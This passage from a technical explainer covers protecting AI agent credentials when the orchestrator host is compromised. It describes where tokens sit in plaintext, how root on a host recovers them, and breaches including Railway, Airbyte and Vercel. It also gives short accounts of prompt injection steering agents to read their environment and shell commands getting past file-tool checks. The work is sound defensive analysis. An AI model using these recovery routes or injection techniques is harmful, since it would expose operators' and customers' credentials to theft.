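# Protecting AI Agent Credentials from a Compromised Orchestrator Host

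## How agents use credentials, and what the orchestrator host can see

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools over many steps. To act on anything beyond its own machine, such as a code repository, a mailbox or a cloud account, the agent needs credentials, which are secrets that lead the other system to accept its requests. Agents complicate the old problem of keeping credentials safe because anyone who can put text in front of the model may be able to steer its decisions. Ordinary software on an ordinary server carries out those decisions, usually with access to the credentials, so an attacker who takes over the server can usually use them without manipulating the model.

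### The parts of a running agent

The model only takes in and produces text. To use a tool, it outputs a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, and other software does the work. That software, the orchestrator, starts agent runs, keeps their state and dispatches their tool calls. The orchestrator host, or "the host", is the machine it runs on, including the operating system. Commands and code that the model writes run in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. Tools are the programs the model can call by name. Some run inside the orchestrator, some in the sandbox, and some on separate servers that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. Outside services receive only requests with credentials attached, and no information about the model.

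Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes a design with nearly the same parts: a harness (the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls), a sandbox and a session. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the session is an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, so it outlives the run that produced it.

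These parts can share one machine or run on separate ones. Anthropic first put everything in a single container, a lightweight environment shared by a group of processes, so code that the model wrote ran in the same place as the credentials. The company later moved the harness out of the container and the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) reports that many frameworks still put the orchestrator in the same container as the worker that runs commands, although the worker needs no secrets of its own. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes that run on another company's machines, while Anthropic still runs the model and tools and manages the session state.

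### Kinds of credential

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, divides agents' credentials into those for tools, such as API keys and access tokens, and those the agent comes across in its environment, such as a one-time password in an email or the session token of a logged-in website. Whether a request must include the secret itself matters most on a compromised host. The lifetimes below for OAuth tokens and signing keys come from GitHub, the code-hosting site. OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorize one program to act on another service without sharing a password.

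| Credential | What travels in the request | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The key itself | Usually until someone revokes it |
| Password | The password itself, at login | Until someone changes it |
| Session cookie | The cookie itself | Until logout or expiry |
| OAuth access token | The token itself | Eight hours by default |
| OAuth refresh token | The token itself, but only to the issuer | About six months |
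| Private signing key | A signature made with the key | No expiry; someone must revoke it |

Everything in the table except the signing key is a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The service recognises the caller only by this secret, so the request has to contain it.

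The standard recommends sending the credential in a request header and discourages putting it in the web address, because servers are likely to log addresses, which would leave another plaintext copy of the credential. Some services, however, accept it only in the address. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault against an economic-data service that accepts its API key only as an address parameter. The call failed because the vault put the key in a header.

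With a signing key, the client never sends its secret to the service. The client holds a private key *sk*, and the service holds the matching public key *pk*. For a message *m*, the client computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends only *m* and *s*. The service then checks that Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) holds. An eavesdropper who sees *m* and *s* can't work out *sk* or sign a different message, but may be able to send the same signed message again. GitHub stores only the public half of such keys, and recommends keeping the private half in a vault that signs on request and never outputs the key. Microsoft requires that arrangement for GitHub Apps that customers connect to one of its own agent products. But Wilcox (2026) finds that most people running GitHub integrations download the key file and load it straight into their program, which leaves the key in memory on their servers.

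Even if the signing key never leaks, the program still uses bearer credentials. It signs a short statement of its identity for GitHub and receives an access token in return. This token is a bearer credential, and the program sends it with every later request.

According to *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), the dominant arrangement is to expose secrets directly to the agent's process through environment variables (named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts), local files or forwarding sockets. An audit reported in *Caging the Agents* (2026) examined a working fleet of agents and found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that every account on the machine could read, and in settings files inside the agents' workspaces.

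### One request, from authorisation to header

Suppose a company has registered its orchestrator as a GitHub App, a third-party program with its own identity and permissions on GitHub. A user asks the agent to open an issue (a bug report or task). In the steps below, the authorisation and the call to GitHub follow GitHub's documentation, and storage and tool dispatch follow common practice.

1. The orchestrator sends the user's browser to GitHub's authorisation page, where the user logs in and approves. The password and the session cookie stay between the browser and GitHub. Neither reaches the host.
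2. GitHub redirects the browser back to the orchestrator with a code in the web address. The code is in plaintext in the browser and in the request that arrives at the host.
3. The orchestrator sends GitHub the code together with its own client secret, which therefore sits in plaintext in the host's memory, and often in its configuration too. GitHub answers with an access token that begins `ghu_` and works for 28,800 seconds, and a refresh token that begins `ghr_` and works for 15,897,600. Both are now in plaintext in the orchestrator's memory.
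4. The orchestrator stores the tokens for later runs. They lie on disk in plaintext unless the orchestrator encrypts them, in which case the host needs some way to decrypt them again.
5. The model reads the user's request and emits a tool call: create an issue, in this repository, with this title. The token has no business in this step. If a developer has put it in the prompt anyway, the model's provider receives a copy and the session log probably keeps another.
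6. The orchestrator, or a tool process that it starts, fetches the access token and assembles the request. The token is in plaintext in that process's memory, and also in its environment if the orchestrator passed it that way.
7. The process hands the request to its TLS library, the code that encrypts web traffic. Up to that call the whole request is plaintext in a memory buffer. From there to GitHub's servers it is ciphertext. GitHub decrypts it, checks that the token carries write permission for issues, and creates the issue.

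The request that the process hands over in the last step begins roughly like this:

```
POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues
Authorization: Bearer ghu_...
```

Agents without a browser, such as command-line tools, can use a variant in which the user types an eight-character code into GitHub's site while the program checks with GitHub every five seconds whether the user has approved the request. This variant leaves the same two tokens in the same memory.

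GitHub limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token. The token carries only permissions that both the app and the user have. For example, if the app can access repositories A and B, and the user can access B and C, the token gives access only to B. The app can further restrict the token to a single repository. The refresh token is more useful to a thief, because its holder can keep getting new access tokens for months, and the client secret that identifies the app is on the same host.

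### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, separates three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit across a network, and in use while a processor works on it. A system can thoroughly encrypt data at rest and in transit and still leave every token readable on the host. When operators answer concerns about stored tokens by saying the data is encrypted, as they often do, that doesn't establish that the host can't read them.

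Encryption at rest protects against someone who gets the storage but not the running machine. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, writes secrets to its database in plaintext by default. An operator can turn on encryption with a locally held key, but according to Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest* this "fails to protect against a host compromise", because the key is in a configuration file on the same host. Workflow tools can have the same weakness. The automation platform n8n encrypts every stored credential with a key from one environment variable, so an attacker who can run code in its process can obtain them all, as *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) explains.

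Kubernetes can instead keep the main key in an external key service. The Kubernetes documentation says that an attacker would then have to compromise both the database and the key service, which is true if the attacker has only a copy of the database. But an attacker who controls the server that does the decrypting can use that server's login to have the key service unlock data, as the server does in normal operation, without compromising the key service itself.

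Encryption in transit protects data only between the two communicating programs, and one of those programs runs on the host. Software with sufficient privileges there can read the data unencrypted, as two systems built to help operators monitor their own agents show. *AgentLoupe* (2026) uses the Linux kernel to attach probes to the functions `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` in common TLS libraries. The probes copy each outgoing request just before encryption and each response just after decryption, without changing the agent's code or placing a proxy in the path. The earlier *AgentSight* (2025) also intercepts agents' TLS traffic from the kernel. An intruder who controls the operating system has the privileges that both systems need.

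That leaves data in use. A program needs the token in plaintext to write it into a header, and on an ordinary machine the operating system can read that plaintext in memory. Preventing this requires hardware support in the form of enclaves, whose memory the operating system cannot access. The protection has to come from hardware because, as the Confidential Computing Consortium explains, a breach in any layer of a computer can undo the security of the layers above it.

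### Five attacker positions

The weakest attacker can only manipulate the model through text it reads, such as an email, a web page or a comment on an issue. The usual defence is to keep secrets out of what the model reads. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a guide from a company that sells login services, gives an example in which a developer put a notification service's key into the model's instructions so that the model could pass it to a tool. In the corrected version, the model supplies only the recipient and the message, and the tool's code reads the key from an environment variable, so the attacker's text can no longer make the model reveal the key.

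At the next level, the attacker can run code in the sandbox, either through a malicious software package or by persuading the model to run a command. An attacker who controls only the text a model reads can sometimes reach this level easily. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks were in individual tools rather than around the whole process, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell. By default, anything such an agent runs has all the permissions of the user who started it, including access to that user's credential files. In Anthropic's original single-container design, an injected instruction "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment".

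The main concern here is an attacker with root, the administrator account that controls the whole operating system, on the orchestrator host. This attacker can read the files, environment variables and memory of every process, attach probes to the TLS library, or alter the orchestrator so that it copies each token as it arrives. A defence against manipulated text may do nothing against this attacker. Auth0's guide says that secrets can "safely exist on the same machine as your agent", even in the same process. That is sound advice against an attacker who can only manipulate the text the agent reads, but an attacker with root can still read a secret stored in an environment variable.

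Defences built for the sandbox need the same caution. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 probes from inside a sandbox, with a vault adding the GitHub token outside it. The GitHub call succeeded, and the probes found no trace of the token in 20 environment variables, 12 likely file locations or the replies of three services that echo back whatever they receive. This is decent, if small, evidence that the token is hidden from code in the sandbox. It does not cover an intruder on the machine that adds the token, and Kenney and colleagues list the vault's token storage and administrative access among the things they did not verify.

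Anthropic's later design keeps outside credentials off the machine that runs the harness. A separate proxy takes a token tied to the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and makes the call. An attacker with root on the harness's machine would find no GitHub token to copy, but could presumably still send the proxy requests of their own. Copying the token would be extraction, where the attacker learns the credential's value and can use it elsewhere and later. Sending requests through the proxy would be misuse in place, where the attacker makes the legitimate holder use the credential.

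Whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on shared hardware, or the cloud account that owns those machines has access below the operating system. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that even with encryption at rest and in transit, a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' ordinary virtual machines without restriction. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for agents, similarly notes that prompt filters, output classifiers and sandboxes are all software that an adversary with enough privilege beneath them can bypass. A stolen cloud login can be enough to gain this kind of access, since its holder can typically copy a machine's disk or start a new machine under the same identity without logging in to the host.

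The last position is physical access, and the sources disagree about what the hardware should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic physical attacks as in scope for enclaves, including reading chilled memory chips, monitoring the memory bus and plugging hostile devices into a port. It excludes only long, invasive work on the chip itself. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors' own security targets exclude all physical attacks. It advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or run their own physically secured machines.

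## How a compromised host recovers credentials

An attacker with root on the orchestrator host can take credentials from running programs, records of earlier runs, encrypted storage that the host can open, and external secret stores that accept the host's identity. The attacker can also alter the host's software to collect credentials that later runs receive. In each case, some system exposes the credentials in plaintext as part of its normal operation, so ordinary encryption does not prevent the theft.

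| Route | What the attacker needs | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Live values | Permission to read files, process environments or memory | Those that programs have loaded |
| Records of past runs | Read access to histories, logs, checkpoints or backups | Those that runs left behind and nobody has deleted |
| Stored ciphertext | The encrypted records, plus the key or the right to use it | Everything stored under that key |
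| Requests to a secret store | The host's identity | Everything the store lets that identity fetch |
| Altered software | Permission to change what the host runs | Those that later runs receive |

### Live values

A working host always holds some credentials in plaintext, because its programs need them to build requests. Those stored in environment variables are the easiest to collect. A program passes a copy of its environment variables to every program it starts, unless a developer has prevented this. An orchestrator that loads twenty keys into its environment at start-up can therefore pass all twenty to a tool that needs only one. Each copy lasts as long as the process holding it, even if someone deletes the key from the settings page it came from.

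An orchestrator that fetches each token just before a request exposes fewer tokens at any moment. But an attacker who stays for a day can collect every token the orchestrator uses that day. Many programming languages also leave old values in memory for a while after the program finishes with them.

Disk encryption doesn't protect credentials on a running machine, because the operating system decrypts files for any process with permission to read them. TLS encrypts credentials only when they are sent over the network, so an attacker who controls the host can read them before that.

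The attacker may need much less than root. In *Incident Report*, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) describe the October breach of their company, Railway, which hosts other developers' applications. The attacker could at first read only some files on a build machine, but that was enough to obtain a credential for Railway's internal systems. Acquia, a website-hosting company, reports in *Customer and Partner actions* (2026) that intruders may have copied configuration data, including environment variables, from customers' environments in November. Acquia told all its customers to delete and reissue the credentials they had stored there.

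### Records of finished runs

Workflow services save the inputs and results of each step so that a long job can resume after a crash. Without this history, a restarted orchestrator might have an agent send the same email or make the same payment twice. But if a developer passes a credential to a step as an input, the history stores the credential too. Logs and traces can record request headers. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state, can include the sandbox's files. Backups copy all of these and often survive the deletion of the originals.

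Agents tend to leave more in their logs than conventional programs do. If the model opens a configuration file to find out why a program is failing, the tool's result contains the whole file, including any passwords, and a log like the one Anthropic keeps for its hosted agents stores every tool result. A key in the prompt can appear many times because orchestrators usually resend the conversation with each call to the model. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), the security company Wiz lists a breach at Warp, which makes a command-line terminal with built-in agents, and links to a press report that the breach exposed AI agent logs. This doesn't establish that the logs contained credentials.

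A workflow service may encrypt its database and all its connections, but it decrypts a job's history for any client it trusts, because a worker needs the contents to resume the job. An attacker who can pass as a trusted client can therefore read the history. Encrypting the inputs before they enter the history would protect them from someone who has only the service's records, but not from someone on the worker's host, which must hold the key.

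The value of an old record to a thief depends on how long the operator keeps it and how long the credential works. Suppose the operator keeps records for a time *R*, and a credential works for a time *L* after a run receives it. An attacker who arrives at time *T* can recover a working credential from a run that received it at time *t* only if

*T* − *t* < min(*R*, *L*).

If a host keeps 30 days of history, GitHub's eight-hour access tokens expose only the runs that received one in the last eight hours, while API keys that work until revoked expose all 30 days of runs. An operator can shorten this window by deleting histories sooner or issuing shorter-lived credentials, but a forgotten backup increases the retention period *R* again.

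### Ciphertext the host can decrypt

Many platforms encrypt each stored credential and decrypt it only when a run needs it. If the key is on the same host, as with the single environment variable that protects n8n's credentials, the attacker just needs to read both. Larger platforms often keep the main key in a separate key service and use a scheme called envelope encryption. To store a secret value *v*, the platform picks a random data key *k* and saves two ciphertexts:

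*c* = Enc(*k*, *v*) and *w* = Enc(*K*, *k*).

The main key *K* stays inside the key service. When a run needs the secret, the host sends *w* to the service and proves its identity. The service checks that this identity may use *K*, decrypts *w* and returns *k*. The host then computes *v* = Dec(*k*, *c*).

An attacker who controls the host can repeat these steps to recover *v* from every record the host is allowed to decrypt, even though *K* never leaves the key service. This includes records for customers whose agents last ran months ago.

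Someone who steals only the database can't use the encrypted credentials in it without the decryption key. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that someone with stolen service credentials copied internal data from TiDB Cloud, a managed database, between 9 September and 7 October. The data included a table of customers' encrypted API keys.

A key service also logs decryption requests and lets the operator block further requests from the host. The log may be coarse, though. If one data key covers all fifty variables in a customer's environment, a single log entry covers all fifty, and investigators can't tell which ones the attacker wanted or kept.

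### Requests under the host's own identity

A host may store no credentials and instead request each one when needed from a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them to approved callers. The host usually identifies itself to the vault with a certificate, a service token or temporary credentials that the cloud provider issues to the machine, and an attacker on the host can present the same thing. Encrypting the vault's storage and connections does not stop the attacker from obtaining secrets, because the vault decrypts them for approved callers and cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from the orchestrator's.

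The vault's access policy determines which credentials the attacker can get. If the host may fetch secrets only for the runs it is currently handling, the attacker gets only those. If it may fetch any customer's secrets at any time, the attacker can also get the credentials of finished runs, even if the host kept nothing from them.

The attacker may not have to stay on the host, because the identity is often a bearer credential too. Heaton describes such a case at Zeabur, a small platform for deploying applications. On 14 and 15 October an attacker used Zeabur's leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variable records belonging to 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrative tokens never expired, and the company had not changed them since January 2024. It missed them when it replaced other credentials after an earlier breach in August. Read and McCarthy report that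 Zeabur is shutting down because of the incident.

### Altered software and later runs

An attacker who can change the orchestrator, one of its tools, or a package it installs can steal credentials issued after the change. The altered program runs where the credentials must appear in plaintext and sends copies to the attacker. Short token lifetimes give less protection because the attacker gets a new token with each run. Replacing stolen credentials doesn't help while the altered program is running, because it will receive the replacements too.

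Operators often try to prevent this by letting production systems run only official releases, but that fails if the attacker can make a release. Defang (2026), whose product deploys applications to customers' cloud accounts, reports that an attacker gained use of a GitHub App it kept for development and testing. The app had more permissions than it needed. On 12 November the attacker used it to push a change to one of Defang's repositories and tagged the change as a release. Defang's production environment trusted release tags, so the attacker's code ran in the build system with access to the production credentials. The attacker copied the credentials and used them to download the company's main database. The visible activity lasted about four and a half hours, and Defang confirmed the theft eleven days later.

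### Railway, October 2026

The Railway breach combined several of these routes. According to Cooper and colleagues, an attacker exploited a previously unknown flaw in Railway's build system at 07:28 UTC on 20 October. Railway ran several customers' builds on the same virtual machine and relied on software to isolate them. The attacker partly escaped this isolation, read some of the machine's own files, and obtained a credential that build servers used to upload finished images and reach a few other internal systems. The attacker tried the credential on various systems, at first without success.

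The credential eventually worked on Temporal, a workflow service that Railway ran itself to schedule the steps of each build. Railway had meant the credential only for completing builds, but Temporal accepted its holder as a trusted client. Through Temporal's interface, the attacker read stored histories of other builds. *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account of Railway's report, gives the number as 353.

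Railway's build tasks contained the environment variables and secrets that it had passed to the build, along with a GitHub token for fetching the source code. A thief could do little with the token because it was read-only and worked for a single repository. The variables were whatever customers had supplied, with no such built-in limits, and the attacker could read them without touching the machines that had run the builds.

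One history came from a build of Railway's support site. The site's code shared a repository with many of Railway's other services, and the build credential could fetch repository snapshots. The attacker used the credential to copy Railway's internal source code, which showed in detail how the company's systems fit together.

An engineer received an alert at 13:58 about unusual calls to the store of finished builds. Railway halted builds at 17:03 and revoked the credential at 17:28, exactly ten hours after the first exploit. By then, the attacker had already copied source code.

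TechRadar (2026) reports that the attacker then used the copied code to find a second way in, a misconfigured authentication mechanism that gave them temporary cloud credentials. Antipov identifies the fault as a trust setting for OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one system accept signed statements of identity from another. With the temporary credentials, the attacker obtained a login key for a management server, where they found the information needed to decrypt customers' variables. TechRadar reports that they also found credentials for the production database that held the encrypted variables.

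According to Antipov, the attacker sent requests to Railway's key management service between 04:42 and 07:14 UTC on 21 October, mostly targeting secrets for AI providers. Railway had encrypted the variables and managed the keys in a separate service, but an intruder with suitable access could apparently use that service much as Railway's own software did. Railway halted builds again at 07:22 and had removed the attacker by 09:24.

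Cooper and colleagues estimate that the attacker decrypted variables for at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The estimate is an upper limit because investigators could tell from the logs which environments' variables could have been decrypted, but not which values the attacker took. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) reports that, because of this uncertainty, when Railway asked AI companies and other providers to revoke keys, it sometimes sent them every key it stored for that provider, including keys that investigators had not confirmed the attacker had accessed. Railway did confirm the compromise of tokens that linked 1,852 users' accounts to outside services such as GitHub.

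Whoever ended up with the stolen keys ran up about $740,000 in charges for AI models. Railway is seeking refunds from the providers and has promised to cover whatever they don't return. Security researcher Taylor Monahan linked about $371,000 in cryptocurrency losses to the breach, but Railway had not confirmed any connection when EconoTimes reported the estimate.

Some Railway customers could also "seal" a variable. Railway's configuration guide, *lock down production project*, explains that nobody can then view the variable in the dashboard or retrieve it through the API. Railway still supplies the value to builds and deployments, so its own systems must be able to obtain the plaintext. Sealing alone would therefore not have stopped an attacker who could use those systems to decrypt variables, and the build history could also have contained sealed values that Railway had passed to a build.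 It is unclear whether this attacker obtained any sealed values. In *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) told customers to replace all their variables and made no exception for sealed ones. In a breach at Vercel, another hosting platform, intruders could read only the variables that customers had not marked "sensitive", according to Trend Micro (2026).

### Airbyte, November 2026

Airbyte copies data between other companies' systems, for example from a sales database to an analytics service, so it stores credentials for both. In *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, its chief executive, Tricot (2026), traces the breach to two weaknesses in public-facing services. One of Airbyte's MCP servers had insufficient security controls, and a tool for building new connectors could reach the company's internal network.

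The attacker began probing both at 2:18 a.m. Pacific time on 16 November. By 11 a.m. they had access to the build system and its secrets, and at 6:20 p.m. they first accessed customers' credentials. Airbyte escalated to a security incident at 10:36 p.m. and had shut down the whole service by 4:45 the next morning. For about 20% of Airbyte Cloud customers, the company either confirmed that the attacker had read their credentials or couldn't rule it out. Neither Airbyte nor IronGate Cybersecurity, the forensic firm it hired, found evidence that the attacker took the data customers were copying. The stolen credentials could still open the systems that data came from, and Tricot warns that each one works until someone revokes it.

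On 25 November, eight days after the shutdown, the attacker published altered images of Airbyte's software, including the main platform and nine connectors, on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run images. The altered images could send credentials to an outside server. They affected jobs on Airbyte's own cloud service and people who installed them to run the open-source version. The first image appeared at 7:02 a.m. Airbyte had stopped downloads by 11:55 and replaced every altered image by 1:40 p.m. Tricot lists publishing on Docker Hub among the abilities the attacker had gained, so some of that access presumably survived the first clean-up.

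The breach did not affect Airbyte Flex, a version whose data plane (the part that moves the data) runs on the customer's own infrastructure. Tricot attributes this to complete isolation between those data planes and Airbyte's cloud. This is good evidence for keeping credentials off a vendor's hosts, but self-hosting did not protect users of the open-source version who installed an altered image.

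### Northflank, Trigger.dev and the wider wave

Northflank and Trigger.dev have published much less. According to Northflank's *Status Page* (2026), the hosting company received an alert from Wiz at 11:43 UTC on 30 October. By 13:58 it was telling customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted" and to replace every key. The warning covered individual workloads' secrets, shared secret groups and global secrets. Just over an hour later, Northflank added that several users had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), a German report from the following day, says the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected.

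Trigger.dev runs long background tasks for developers. On 1 November, its chief technology officer reported in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) that an attacker had gained access to environment variables for some customer organisations. The company had blocked the exploit, which Allam did not describe.

These breaches were part of a larger series. By 30 October, Read and McCarthy had counted at least nine platforms for AI developers that had disclosed incidents that month. They found no single flaw or shared dependency behind the incidents, but the public reports described attackers searching specifically for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. By Heaton's count, six suppliers disclosed leaked secrets within one week, including the AI gateway LiteLLM.

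Read and McCarthy also followed two keys stolen in a breach at one unnamed vendor. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with one model request, during a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. For the next few days they made only 14 to 120 calls a day on each key, apparently to check that it still worked. Heavy use of one key began four days after its first test. The thief made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model-hosting service over thirty hours, until someone dealt with the key. About 90% of the calls succeeded. They came from outside the vendor's systems, so removing the intruder from those systems would not have stopped them.

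### Where agents came in

Railway, Northflank, Acquia, Defang and Zeabur are general platforms for building or hosting software. They store the same kinds of secret as an agent orchestrator, and many of the stolen keys were for AI models, but their accounts of what happened don't describe attacks on agent runs. Airbyte is also a general data service, but one of the entry points was a server built for agents to connect to. Trigger.dev is closer to an orchestrator, since it sells its service for running AI agents and as an alternative to Temporal, but Allam does not specify whether the exposed variables belonged to agents. Warp and OpenCode make agent products, in OpenCode's case a coding agent.

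The clearest evidence about retained credentials therefore comes from Railway's build system, and it applies to agents only by analogy. The analogy is close because build systems and orchestrators both start jobs for many users, pass secrets to those jobs, run code they can't fully trust and keep a history of each job.

Agents played a more direct part on the attackers' side. Tricot believes that autonomous agents enabled the Airbyte attack, and investigators found evidence of an open-source framework, most likely Artex, that runs known attack techniques at high speed. Cooper and colleagues describe their defence of Railway as "a contest of agent speed" against models with their safety refusals removed. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs of attacks by swarms of agents. At Airbyte, the first access to customers' credentials came about 16 hours after the first probe. At Railway,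 the first requests to the key service came about 21 hours after the first exploit, even though engineers had detected the intruder within seven hours and were working in shifts to keep them out.

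## Hidden secrets and unreadable secrets

Vendors describe stored credentials as sealed, sensitive, protected or encrypted. Customers can't tell from these labels whether an attacker with root on the host could read the credentials, because the people who are kept from reading them differ from product to product. A claim of secrecy is clear only if it specifies who can't read the credential, starting when, and under what assumptions.

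### Defining the two terms

A secret is unreadable to a party from a given time, under a given set of assumptions, if from then on the party cannot obtain the value or anything that works in its place, even with all its privileges. A secret is hidden from a party if an interface does not show it or a rule forbids showing it, but the party could get it another way.

The definition covers substitutes because services often accept them in place of the secret. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a protocol that lets agents use secrets without holding them, treats anything derived from a secret as equivalent to that secret if the service accepts it. Without this rule, a host that can't read a signing key would seem safe even while it held an access token that the service had issued in return for a signature.

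A secret can be unreadable to one person and only hidden from another. Suppose a company stores a database password in a field that its hosting platform never displays after it is saved. An employee who can only open the dashboard can't read the password, assuming the dashboard has no flaws. The password is only hidden from a developer who can deploy code, because they could deploy a program that sends it to them. Anyone with root access to the machine that runs the program can read the password from memory.

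The time of the compromise matters because hosts delete credentials. If an orchestrator uses a token on Monday and then erases every copy, an intruder who arrives on Tuesday can't read it, but one who was already there on Monday may have it. A forgotten backup would mean that not every copy was erased.

Assumptions about software can fail too. NEAR AI sells access to AI models and offers a confidential mode. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that runs the models, and gained the ability to run code on one server. On 8 November the attacker could have observed the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

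Yu and colleagues consider attackers who can control the agent, control the network, read the stored data of the component that holds the secrets, or read that component's memory while it runs. Their basic standard for a secure design requires resistance only to the first two, and they treat resistance to the others as extra. An attacker with root on the machine that holds the secrets can do all four, so a design can meet the basic standard and still give this attacker every credential.

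### What common measures deny to root

The table orders the usual measures by how much they deny to root on the host.

| Measure | Who can't get the value | How root gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Log masking | Someone who can read only the logs | Reads it in memory, before the masking |
| Placeholder shown to the model | The model, and anyone who can only steer it | Reads the store, or the process that inserts the real value |
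| File permissions | Other ordinary accounts on the machine | Opens the file |
| Write-only field | People who can use only the dashboard or API | Reads it when the platform delivers it to a program on the host |
| Encryption with a key on the host | Someone who has only the storage | Reads the key and decrypts |
| Encryption with a remote key the host may call | Someone who has the storage but can't call the key service | Asks the service to decrypt, until the operator blocks the host |
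| Value never in memory the host can read | Root, while the assumptions hold | Can't, but may be able to have the credential used |

Log masking can leave some secrets visible to the people it is meant to hide them from. In July, the hosting platform Vercel began removing sensitive values from build logs, but only if they are at least 32 characters long (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). If a program prints a 20-character password, the password stays in the log.

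File permissions stop other users from reading a secret, but root can override them. A write-only field protects a little more because the platform may keep the value on another machine and deliver it only to hosts that need it. In that case, root on one host can't read values meant for other hosts.

A measure's place in the table can depend on which machine runs each of its parts. If a proxy on another machine replaces the placeholder, the real credential never has to enter the orchestrator host's memory, though root on the proxy's machine can still read it. Jin and colleagues' broker runs on the same machine as the agent. They exclude attackers with local root from their security claims because root could read the broker's memory or replace its program.

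### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel's customers could mark an environment variable "sensitive" to stop the dashboard from displaying its value. In April 2026 the company disclosed a breach in which the attacker could apparently read only the variables that were not marked this way.

The attack began at Context.ai, which makes AI office software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for it with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. The attacker apparently used an OAuth token stolen from Context.ai to enter the employee's Google account. Vercel (2026) says the attacker went on to reach the employee's Vercel account and then internal systems, where they could "enumerate and decrypt" variables that customers had not marked sensitive.

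Accounts differ on whether Vercel encrypted the exposed variables. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes them as unencrypted in storage, but also reports the chief executive's statement that Vercel encrypted every customer variable at rest. That statement fits Vercel's description of the exposed variables as ones that "decrypt to plaintext". It also fits Vercel's original announcement of sensitive variables, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, which says that Vercel encrypted all variables but could decrypt sensitive ones only during builds. If the chief executive is right, the attacker got the ordinary variables because the systems they had reached could decrypt them.

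Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had accessed sensitive values. The finding has some weight because its investigators reviewed logs of variable reads, but it comes from the company itself and concerns one attacker with one kind of access. An intruder in the build system, where Railway's attacker started, might have obtained sensitive values when Vercel decrypted them for builds.

Many customers had probably left credentials unprotected because the sensitive setting was off by default. The day after the disclosure, Vercel announced that new variables would be sensitive by default. It has since replaced the setting with two types of variable, described in its *Config and Secret environment variables*. After saving a value, team members can read it if it is a Config, but can only replace it if it is a Secret.

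A running program still needs the value of a Secret variable. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* states that the value "remains available to your deployments". Vercel's tutorial *Secret env vars* gives the example of a web application that checks incoming requests against a shared secret. The reader replaces the old variable with a new one of type Secret without changing the code, which still reads `process.env.DROP_WEBHOOK_SECRET`. Without the value, the application can't check requests and returns an error. An API key has to reach the program too, so an attacker who controls the program, or the machine it runs on, can read the key there.

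### OpenClaw's stated limits

The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, openly describes the limits of its secret store. When an operator saves a credential as "protected", the agent receives a placeholder instead. Software at the edge of the system replaces the placeholder with the real value as the request leaves, and rejects any apparent placeholder it doesn't recognise. An optional proxy makes this replacement only for destinations the operator has tied to the credential.

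A protected credential is hidden from the model, but administrators can retrieve its value through a separate function. The store is a SQLite database file that only the account owning it can read or write. The documentation says the store is not a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys, and directs operators with stricter needs to external vaults. It also warns that the secret system doesn't stop an agent from reading files if the agent can run commands directly on the host. An attacker with root could presumably do at least as much.

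Two of the stated limits would remain even if the store were perfect. A permitted service can send the credential back in its reply, where the agent can see it. An agent that never sees a credential can also still misuse the service that the credential opens.

### What secrecy has to cover

The most basic requirement is that the host can't read the credential in storage or in use. For storage, Yu and colleagues reject encryption whose key is kept in the same place as the ciphertext. For protection during use, they conclude that software relying on the operating system to separate processes generally fails, while hardware enclaves may succeed. In their protocol, a separate component called the custodian decrypts the secret in its memory and makes the request. They concede that no protocol can prevent code running inside the custodian from reading the secret while it is decrypted.

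A later break-in also shouldn't expose credentials from finished runs. Operators sometimes try to ensure this by changing encryption keys, which is not enough. Suppose a platform stores a token *s* in March as

*c*₁ = Enc(*K*₁, *s*)

and in April replaces this with

*c*₂ = Enc(*K*₂, *s*).

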